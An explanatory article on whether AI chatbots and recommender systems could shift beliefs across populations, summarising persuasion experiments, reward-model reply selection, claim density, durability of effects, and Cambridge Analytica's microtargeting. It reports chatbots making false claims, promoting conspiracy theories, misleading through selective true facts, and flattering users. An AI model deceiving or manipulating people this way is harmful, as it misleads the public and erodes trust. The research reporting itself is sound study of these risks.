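# Could AI persuasion and personalised reinforcement shape belief and deference across whole populations?

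## What shaping a population's beliefs would involve

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what large numbers of people believe, favour or do. Governments, churches, advertisers and political parties have practised it for centuries through speech, print and later broadcasting. Software now does some of this persuading. Social media platforms choose which posts each person sees, apps reward people for coming back, and chatbots answer questions and argue in fluent prose. These systems act on individuals, but on millions of them at once. Whether anyone could use them to lead a whole population to adopt a belief, or a habit of following a machine's advice, depends partly on how strongly they affect each person, how many people they reach, for how long, and against what opposition.

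### Origins of the worry

The idea of designing human behaviour is older than AI. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how the consequences of an action shape later behaviour, imagined a community run on such principles in his novel *Walden Two* (1948). In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he argued that society needed a technology of behaviour to deal with problems such as overpopulation and war, and that an entrenched belief in free will stood in its way. In 2018, concern shifted to personal data when newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had used the Facebook data of tens of millions of people for political advertising without their informed consent.

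Chatbots have renewed concern about mass persuasion. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Lee (2023) reported the remark in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, amid growing fears about the technology. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman discussed why accidental persuasion worried him more than a deliberate takeover by AI. Skinner's planners and Cambridge Analytica's clients knew what they wanted people to do, but an AI system could also shift opinion in a direction nobody has chosen.

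### Belief, deference, dependence and obedience

An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something. Surveys usually measure it as agreement with a statement, often on a five- or seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, though some chatbot experiments use a scale from 0 to 100. Persuasion changes a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions by offering reasons or information that the person can inspect. Manipulation changes them by deceiving the person or bypassing their judgement. Deference means accepting another's judgement in place of one's own. Dependence means relying on a system so much that going without it causes distress or impairs functioning. Obedience means doing what one is told, whether or not one believes it is right.

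A driver with a satnav can show all six. His preference for the ring road over the city centre is an attitude. If live traffic on the screen changes his mind, that is persuasion. If the makers display a false traffic jam to send him past a sponsor's petrol station, they have manipulated him. On most days he takes a turning because the satnav recommends it, without checking a map, which is deference. If he cannot find his way to work when the battery dies, he has become dependent. If his employer orders every driver to follow the satnav, he may obey even when he is sure the route is wrong. He may also believe that the satnav gives the best route without depending on it, because he still knows the way himself.

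Researchers define some of these terms differently. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. The term covers both rational persuasion, which appeals to evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. The paper treats deception as a kind of manipulation and excludes coercion, such as a threat of violence, from persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on that scheme and adds a useful test: rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny.

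El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client about his body in the same session. Chatbots raise a similar difficulty when they support an argument with twenty factual claims, several of them false. The listener has been given reasons he could check, but he probably won't.

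Definitions of persuasion also differ on whether it must be intentional. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) follows social psychology in defining persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence. El-Sayed and colleagues count an AI system's output as persuasive if it is likely to convince, regardless of intent. Their definition suits software better, because a program that promotes whatever people click on may change what they think even though it isn't designed to spread any particular opinion.

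### The technology

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user, usually by predicted engagement. It gathers candidate posts or videos, estimates from past behaviour how likely the user is to click, comment or keep watching, and puts the items with the highest estimates first. This is a form of personalisation, which means choosing or writing content for an individual using data about them. The recommender doesn't write content, but it influences people through what it shows them first and what it never shows them.

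A large language model (LLM) is the program at the core of a chatbot. It has learned from a vast amount of text to produce text one fragment at a time, by estimating what is likely to come next. Unlike a poster or a television advertisement, it can respond to an objection someone has just raised.

Post-training is the further training that gives an LLM its manner and goals after it has learned from raw text. Developers use it to make chatbots helpful and polite, but they can use the same methods for other ends, such as persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this openly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They trained some models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive dialogues from an earlier experiment. They also built a reward model, a second program trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's belief.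 At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. Getting fifty likes on a photograph makes a person more likely to post another, and the timing of such rewards matters as well as their number. Reinforcement learning applies the same idea to machines. A program learns by trial and error which actions bring more of a numerical reward. Both processes can happen at once, as when an app rewards its user for returning and uses the user's clicks or ratings as the reward it learns from. If people give higher ratings to chatbots that agree with them, training on those ratings can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

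### How researchers measure influence

Opinions change for many reasons, so a researcher who questions people before and after a conversation cannot attribute the whole change to the conversation. Random assignment solves this problem by making large groups alike on average, so any later difference between them, beyond what chance would produce, must come from what they saw or read. In an August 2025 experiment, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for an immigration policy, a short video of a human advocate making the same case, or a placebo video unrelated to politics. The group that receives no persuasion is called the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues define a chatbot's effect as the difference in average agreement between the people it tried to persuade and a control group.

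A cheaper method is to ask people how persuasive a message seems. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) warn against this because these impressions rarely track actual changes of opinion. They criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such impressions to rate the political risk of its o1 model.

Studies report persuasion effects in different units. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rise in average agreement from 40 to 50 is 10 percentage points. Percentages without the word "points" usually describe a ratio, which can sound far more dramatic. When Hackenburg and colleagues told chatbots to argue with facts, the effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction. The factual instruction was therefore 27% more persuasive, a difference of 2.3 points. Other researchers use standard deviations, which measure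 how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation for a question is 30 points, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations is 4.5 points.

Every estimate is also uncertain because of chance. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for immigrants' access to college benefits moved people by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from their standard error, runs from about 0.31 to 0.42. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect. The interval accounts for chance in who was assigned to which group, but not for differences between paid survey-takers and everyone else.

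A rise in average agreement doesn't show how many people changed sides, though it is easy to read points of agreement as percentages of people. Suppose 100 voters' agreement with a proposal averages 40 out of 100, and a conversation raises each of them by 10 points. A voter who moves from 15 to 25 still opposes the proposal, and one who started at 80 already supported it. Only those who started just below 50 cross the midpoint, and that could be five people or thirty. The average would rise just as much if ten people went from 0 to 100 and the other ninety stayed where they were. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a ten-point shift to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer while still preferring white wine.

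In the trial by Chen and colleagues, the size and durability of the effect depend on how it is measured. Their 0.363, an average over three questions, corresponds to about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. On one of those questions, whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state tuition, the share of people in favour rose by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, 57% of the initial change in the average remained, but the rise in the share had shrunk to about 5 points, less than 40% of its original size. Part of that gap may come from the average covering three questions and the share only one.

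Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that chatbots shifted support for election candidates by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and note that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The first figure measures warmth towards a candidate and the second measures votes, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how much stronger chatbots are than advertising.

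Persuasion may also change people's attitudes without changing their behaviour, or change their behaviour with little effect on their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions, which required only a name and an email address. In their second experiment, signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, while support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. A chatbot version's effect on attitudes was only weakly correlated with its effect on signing (0.05 across 15 versions and 0.18 across eight). That is too few versions to rule out a moderate link, but a separation is more believable because attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did.

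### From one person to a population

Psychologists have long treated persuasion as a sequence that can fail at any stage. According to The Communication Initiative, William McGuire distinguished twelve steps, beginning with exposure to a message and attention to it. Chen and colleagues use a shorter version from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. To influence a whole population, a persuader must reach people, hold their attention, change their minds, make the change last, and withstand rival influence.

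A campaign's effect is the product of how many people it reaches, what share of them talk to the chatbot, and how much each conversation lastingly changes their views, so a low value for any one of these limits the total. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73, or under 1%, sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, an advertisement that reached 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If each conversation had the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks in the survey experiment, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes, fewer than one for every two thousand people who saw the advertisement. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would double that gain, while getting a fifth of the audience to talk to it would raise the gain to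 1.3 million votes.

The economics paper *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) also separates whether a person attends to a message at all from how far the message moves someone who does. Experiments that pay participants mostly secure their attention in advance. Participants in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues could have collected their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, which suggests some real interest. However, they had signed up to take a survey, and the researchers say it is unclear whether people would hold such conversations in their own time.

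In the same study, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect was still measurable after one month. A persuader who needs a majority on election day must therefore reach people shortly before the vote or reach them repeatedly.

Rivals complicate every step in shaping a population's beliefs. Vargiu and Nai point out that outside the laboratory, people meet many competing messages and can ignore any of them. Opponents may also be able to weaken an AI's influence by discrediting it, without winning the argument. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded people less when they had reason to think it politically biased.

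These limits matter most for an outsider who has to buy an audience. A company that runs a popular feed or chatbot already has people's attention every day, and a government that controls the media can silence its rivals. A government may also not need to change anyone's mind if it only wants people to obey.

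## How far a conversation with an AI moves opinion

In experiments, chatting by text with a chatbot for about ten minutes typically moves people's opinions on a policy question by 8 to 14 points out of 100. Most of that change disappears within months, and opinions about well-known politicians move less.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive, with three experiments on British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The 76,977 responses came from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, explained their view in writing, exchanged messages with one of 19 LLMs and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues in areas such as healthcare, immigration and housing.

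To test whether conversation itself adds anything, the researchers had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead. A message written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points further. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. Conversation was therefore about 50% more persuasive than reading. Part of that gain may reflect longer exposure, since the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and most people can read 200 words in about one minute.

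### Size, post-training and instructions

Larger models persuade somewhat better. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by its training computation and found that each tenfold increase went with a gain of 1.6 points. The gain was 1.8 points in the fairest comparison, which used freely downloadable models that the researchers had taught to converse in the same way. Among the companies' finished products, the trend was weak and uncertain (0.3 points, 95% interval −1.2 to 1.9), probably because each company post-trains its models differently.

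Post-training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. OpenAI released versions of GPT-4o in August 2024 and March 2025 that are probably equally large, but the later version moved people's opinions 3.5 points further. The researchers' trend line predicts a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in computation. The later version, at 11.8 points, also moved opinion more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), which are probably several times its size. Companies don't disclose their post-training methods, so outsiders cannot tell which change made the difference.

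The researchers also gave each model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's own views before arguing, which is called deep canvassing. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, 2.3 points ahead of the basic one, and the next best was 1.4 points ahead. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. They may still work well for human persuaders, because people may find an AI less empathic than a person when it asks about their feelings. Giving the model personal details about the participant added only 0.4 points.

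To estimate the effect of combining every advantage, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose mix of chatbot, training and instruction looked most persuasive. Those conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 points across all conditions. The effect was 26.1 points among people who had disagreed with the statement at the start and so had more room to move.

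### How a reward model picks a reply

The reward model in this study was a copy of GPT-4o. The researchers trained it on conversations from earlier experiments to predict a participant's final answer from the conversation up to a given point.

Suppose a new participant writes that nationalising the railways would cost too much. The chatbot drafts twelve replies (twenty in the third experiment). One appeals to fairness, another describes fares abroad, and a third compares the cost of buying the train companies with the profits they pay out. The reward model is given the conversation so far with each draft added in turn, and predicts how strongly the participant will end up agreeing. If it predicts 48, 51 and 55 for these three and less for the rest, the system sends only the third draft. The process repeats after the participant's next message.

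This method leaves the chatbot unchanged, because the reward model only chooses among replies the chatbot generates. It still added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two versions of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, which had averaged 7.3 points without it. Training the same models to imitate persuasive dialogues added only 0.3 points, which could be chance. In the first version of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues put the smaller Llama's improvement at roughly 6 to 9 points, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

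The companies' own models gained much less, about 0.6 points on average. Their drafts may be so similar that choosing the best makes little difference. The researchers also let the reward model choose only among drafts written under one instruction, and they expect that choosing across several would work better.

These results matter for who could build a persuasive chatbot. A company's safeguards offer little protection if a reward model can make a small model that anyone can download equally persuasive. But training the reward model requires data, and few groups outside research institutes and technology companies have tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions they measured before and after.

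### Elections in three countries

Most people have given little thought to many of those 707 issues, whereas a voter may have firm views about a presidential candidate. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates during the 2024 American presidential, 2025 Canadian federal or 2025 Polish presidential election campaign. According to Nature Asia (2025), a news service of the journal's publisher, participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. It still changed their preferences more than video advertisements usually do.

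The effects were smaller in the United States than in Canada and Poland, and prior knowledge may be the reason. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about, and most Americans in 2024 already knew a lot about Donald Trump, who had served a term as president. But the three countries also differ in their parties, their media and how firmly voters identify with one side, so the comparison cannot show that prior knowledge explains the gap.

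Nature Asia reports that arguments about policy and evidence persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's personality. In all three countries, chatbots that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those that supported the opponent, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that imbalances in the models' knowledge are the cause. If so, two campaigns that use the same chatbot honestly could still spread different amounts of false information.

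### AI against practised human persuaders

A persuasive chatbot matters less if a campaign could get the same result by hiring people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders directly. Participants in Britain discussed one of ten policy statements by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Some talked to chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI that were told to argue with information. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

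| Persuader | Preparation | Effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
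| AI | Instruction to provide information | About 13 |

The debaters, canvassers and tournament winners had good reason to try hard, since the best performers could win prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool showed debaters how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. Coaching made their messages 19% longer but only about one point more persuasive, and that gain could have been due to chance. Even the best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in the same studies.

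Among participants who had opposed a statement, 48% crossed the midpoint of the scale to support it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans.

Much of this advantage comes from speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In a second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the chatbots to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply. The full-speed AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the estimated difference between the slowed AI and the debaters was zero, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points.

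The experiment may exaggerate the advantage an AI would have over a well-organised campaign. To keep out text written by AI, the researchers stopped participants from copying and pasting. They also stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for an answer. A real campaign could remove some of this handicap by giving its staff prepared paragraphs. Canvassers also usually work face to face, where tone of voice and physical presence may help them.

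The AI did better than the canvassers at raising money too. A further experiment used 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, and those who gave donated more. However, giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller commitment than a monthly direct debit. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

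### The claim-density account

If speed matters because it lets the AI say more, then conversations that contain more information should be more persuasive. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, such as "rents rose by 9% last year" but not "housing is a mess".

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight instructions they gave the chatbots. Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, with a correlation of 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because it rests on averages for only eight instructions in each round of conversations. In a wider analysis across every model, instruction and training method, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

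The contest with human experts gave stronger support to the idea that persuasion depends on the number of claims made. The full-speed AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. Slowing the AI also changed participants' opinions of it as this idea predicts. Their ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by only 7.

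These results fall short of proof. The figure of 89% describes differences between the averages of 13 groups, which don't show how much individuals vary. Slowing the AI changed the number of claims it made, but also the length of its messages and the time people waited for them. Neither study varied the number of claims alone.

The debaters' results also suggest that people can be as persuasive as an AI while making fewer claims. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, to between four and five. They were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made about 12. When the researchers compared all the human and AI persuaders at equal numbers of claims, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive, although the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero.

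Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little to the effect. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If a chatbot gives a sceptic ten reasons to support a nuclear power station, each reason may sway him slightly, or he may ignore nine and change his mind because of the one about his heating bill. He may also follow none of them closely and conclude that a position with so many arguments behind it is probably right.

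The existing data fit all three explanations. In the first two, listeners respond to the content of the arguments, so a persuader needs good ones. If people respond only to the number of arguments, as the third explanation holds, ten weak ones would persuade them as well as ten strong ones.

### Why false claims persuade

Pushing chatbots to make more claims also makes them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check the chatbots' claims in the 2025 study, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information, its claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Selecting replies with a reward model lowered accuracy by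 about 2 percentage points. In the 500 conversations chosen for maximum persuasion, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The evidence suggests that this pattern arises because a chatbot makes more mistakes when it makes more claims, rather than because falsehoods themselves persuade people. When the researchers told one Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all their conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not help predict persuasion once they had allowed for the total number of claims.

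False claims still worked about as well as true ones in the contest with human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with accurate ones. A participant who reads that a policy cut waiting times by 14% in Denmark can't easily tell whether it did, and more statistics arrive before he has time to look it up.

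Conspiracy theories are a harder test of this, because a chatbot that promotes them usually has to defend something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. The researchers checked the theories and rated 91% of them as false.

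The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in the theory, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. With the ordinary version, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9, so OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference. These figures compare belief before and after the conversation, without a control group, but earlier studies of this kind found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else.

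Arguing for the truth did produce large shifts more often. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. But participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as slightly stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and said it had given them more new information.

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. The rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theory worked about as well as before. The share of clearly false claims among those made in favour of the theories fell from 23% to 6%. The model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began to present the evidence and ended up arguing against the theory,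 and in these conversations belief fell by 14 points.

When the model did follow its instructions, it was still 64% as effective at misleading people. A chatbot can mislead with true statements by choosing them selectively and omitting context, a practice known as paltering. For example, to persuade someone that vaccines contain tracking devices, it could accurately describe secret medical experiments that governments once carried out on their own citizens, and a fact-checker who checked each sentence would find no errors.

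Instructing the chatbot to be accurate reduced its persuasiveness far more than permission to fabricate had increased persuasiveness in the 2025 study, probably because the subject matter differed. A chatbot arguing for a change in housing policy can find plenty of true evidence, so inventions add little. One claiming that NASA faked the moon landings has much less true evidence to use, so an instruction to be truthful removes a large part of its case.

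The fourth experiment tested newer models with their normal safeguards but allowed them to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, xAI's Grok 4 by 20.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. About 41% of Claude's claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, so the models that made more false claims were not more persuasive. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief among its participants fell by 14 points. GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists this use, although the other three developers had not.

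A false belief may also spread less easily than it forms. In the same experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to publish it. After arguments against a theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After arguments for a theory, that share rose by no more than 9 points with any model, a rise that could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they tell others than about what they believe, though nobody in the experiment published anything.

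### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 study, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on opinion was still measurable after one month. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* gives a similar figure for candidate preferences, with about a third of the effect remaining after more than a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policy statements again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and 2,782 did. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About 14% of the AI's effect therefore remained, although the interval is consistent with anything from 3% to about 25%.

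Most of the loss seems to come early. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, as the one-month figures suggest, 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.1 after five months. The 1.9 points that remained imply that the decline slows and leaves a small effect, though the two studies used different models and issues. This remaining effect also makes it less likely that participants had told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would remember to keep that up for that long.

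Counterarguments can remove an effect much sooner. After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them and had a second chatbot correct the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the study. The conditions favoured correction, because it came immediately and addressed the exact claims each person had just read. In ordinary life, people who hear a false claim may never see it rebutted.

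None of these studies measured what happens when someone talks to the same persuasive chatbot every week. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, or people might get used to the chatbot's arguments and stop responding to them.

### Paid volunteers and willing listeners

Participants in all these British experiments signed up through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted their 2025 results to match the British population in age, sex and education, and the main findings stayed the same. This adjustment cannot correct for other differences between participants and the public, such as a greater willingness to read long messages about politics. In the contest with experts, people could return to discuss several issues, so those who enjoyed the task may have contributed more conversations, but the AI's lead also held in participants'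 first sessions.

For their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues chose people who were undecided, with an average belief of about 55 out of 100 in the first experiment. Their results therefore don't show that a chatbot could convert someone who finds a theory absurd, or strengthen the belief of someone who already accepts it. Participants who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

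Every conversation took place in writing and between strangers. A friend's text message or a doctor's advice may influence people more than a message from a chatbot or a hired debater. The AI's speed would also be less of an advantage in spoken conversation, where it cannot deliver 300 words in a second.

Participants also gave the chatbots their attention. In the contest with experts, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants could end it after the second exchange, but they had signed up for a study that paid about £12 an hour. Outside a study, someone who receives 300 words about rail policy from an unfamiliar chatbot can stop reading after the first line.

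## Whether tailoring messages to the individual makes them more persuasive

Microtargeting means choosing messages for people according to their individual characteristics. The idea is that someone who ignores a message about rail policy might read one about his own commute. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, divides microtargeting into tailoring, which means constructing a message to appeal to a specific audience, and targeting, which means delivering it so that only that audience sees it.

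A campaign that tailors its messages to individuals goes through four steps. It collects data about people, such as voting records, purchases or the pages they like on Facebook. From the data it infers traits it can't observe directly, such as how sociable someone is. It then picks or writes a message to suit those traits, and pays a platform to deliver it. A mistake at one step spoils the later ones. If the campaign takes a shy woman for an outgoing one, it will send her the wrong advertisement, however well written it is. LLMs have made it much cheaper to write a separate message for every voter, but those messages still depend on accurate data.

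### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica made the boldest claims for this method. In its marketing material, the company claimed to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. Christopher Wylie, the whistleblower who exposed the company, said it had built models to exploit what it knew about people and "target their inner demons" (the *Observer*, quoted by the news site Verdict).

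Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), examined 42 computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents. In a letter to Parliament reporting its final findings, it concluded that Cambridge Analytica's claim to hold 5,000 data points per person may have been an exaggeration. The company's richest set of consumer data contained about 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people, and its personality inventories contained ten on each of 30 million.

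The Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic whose personality quiz app had about 300,000 users. The app also collected data about their Facebook friends, and Facebook estimated the total at up to 87 million people. Kogan used the quiz answers and likes to predict the personalities of both users and friends. Cambridge Analytica matched his data on about 30 million American voters to its own files by name, date of birth and location. It then scored each person on other traits, such as partisanship, and grouped similar people together for advertising.

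The ICO found that the company did this mostly with standard, freely available software. Its models predicted the traits of people in their training data with some success, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that staff doubted the predictions and worried about their leaders' public statements. The ICO could not determine which of Kogan's data, if any, the company used in a particular campaign. The evidence shows that the company collected data and inferred traits on a huge scale, but not that its messages changed anyone's vote.

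### What tailoring can gain

Tailoring only helps if different people respond best to different messages. Its benefit is the average effect when each person receives the message that works best on them, minus the average effect when everyone receives the single message that works best overall. If eᵢ(m) is the effect of message m on person i, then:

Gain = averageᵢ [ maxₘ eᵢ(m) ] − maxₘ [ averageᵢ eᵢ(m) ]

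The first term is the average effect when each person receives the message that works best for them. The second is the average effect when everyone receives the single message that works best on average.

Suppose a campaign has two messages and its audience consists of two equally large groups:

| Message | Effect on group 1 (points) | Effect on group 2 (points) | Average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
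| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Each group's better message | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Tailoring gains 1 point here, because it has an average effect of 3 points, while sending either message to everyone has an average effect of 2. If both groups instead moved 3 points in response to message A and 1 point in response to message B, the campaign should send A to everyone, and tailoring would gain nothing.

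The formula holds only if the campaign knows how each person will respond. If it puts only three-quarters of people in the right group, the average effect of tailoring in this example falls to 2.5 points and the gain falls to half a point. If it guesses at random, the gain disappears, and if its guesses are worse than random, tailoring is less persuasive than not tailoring.

Finding the best single message takes work too. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that young, progressive campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on less political swing voters. Campaigns can correct this by testing their advertisements. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 such tests by American campaigns, covering 617 advertisements, in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*. Tailoring has less to add for a campaign that has tested its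 advertisements than for one that relies on its staff's instincts.

### Matching advertisements to personality

The best-known field evidence for tailoring comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). The researchers' advertisements reached about 3.7 million people on Facebook and its partner platforms. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by their likes instead. In a database of people who had taken a personality test, those who liked the science fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverted, and those who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

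"Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion" (2017) reports three studies. The largest advertised a beauty retailer to 3.1 million women, with some advertisements designed for extraverts and others for introverts. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one. Purchases were rare in both groups, at about 15 per 100,000 women reached with matched advertisements and about 10 per 100,000 with mismatched ones. Matching made no difference to how many women clicked.

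In the second study, the researchers advertised a crossword app to people who were high or low in openness, the trait of preferring novelty to convention. People were 1.31 times as likely to install the app when the ad matched their level of openness, but the gain came mainly from people low in openness. In the third, the researchers promoted a puzzle game to an audience they had identified as introverted. A message about winding down after a hard day produced about 15% more installations per person reached than the company's usual message, "Ready? FIRE!".

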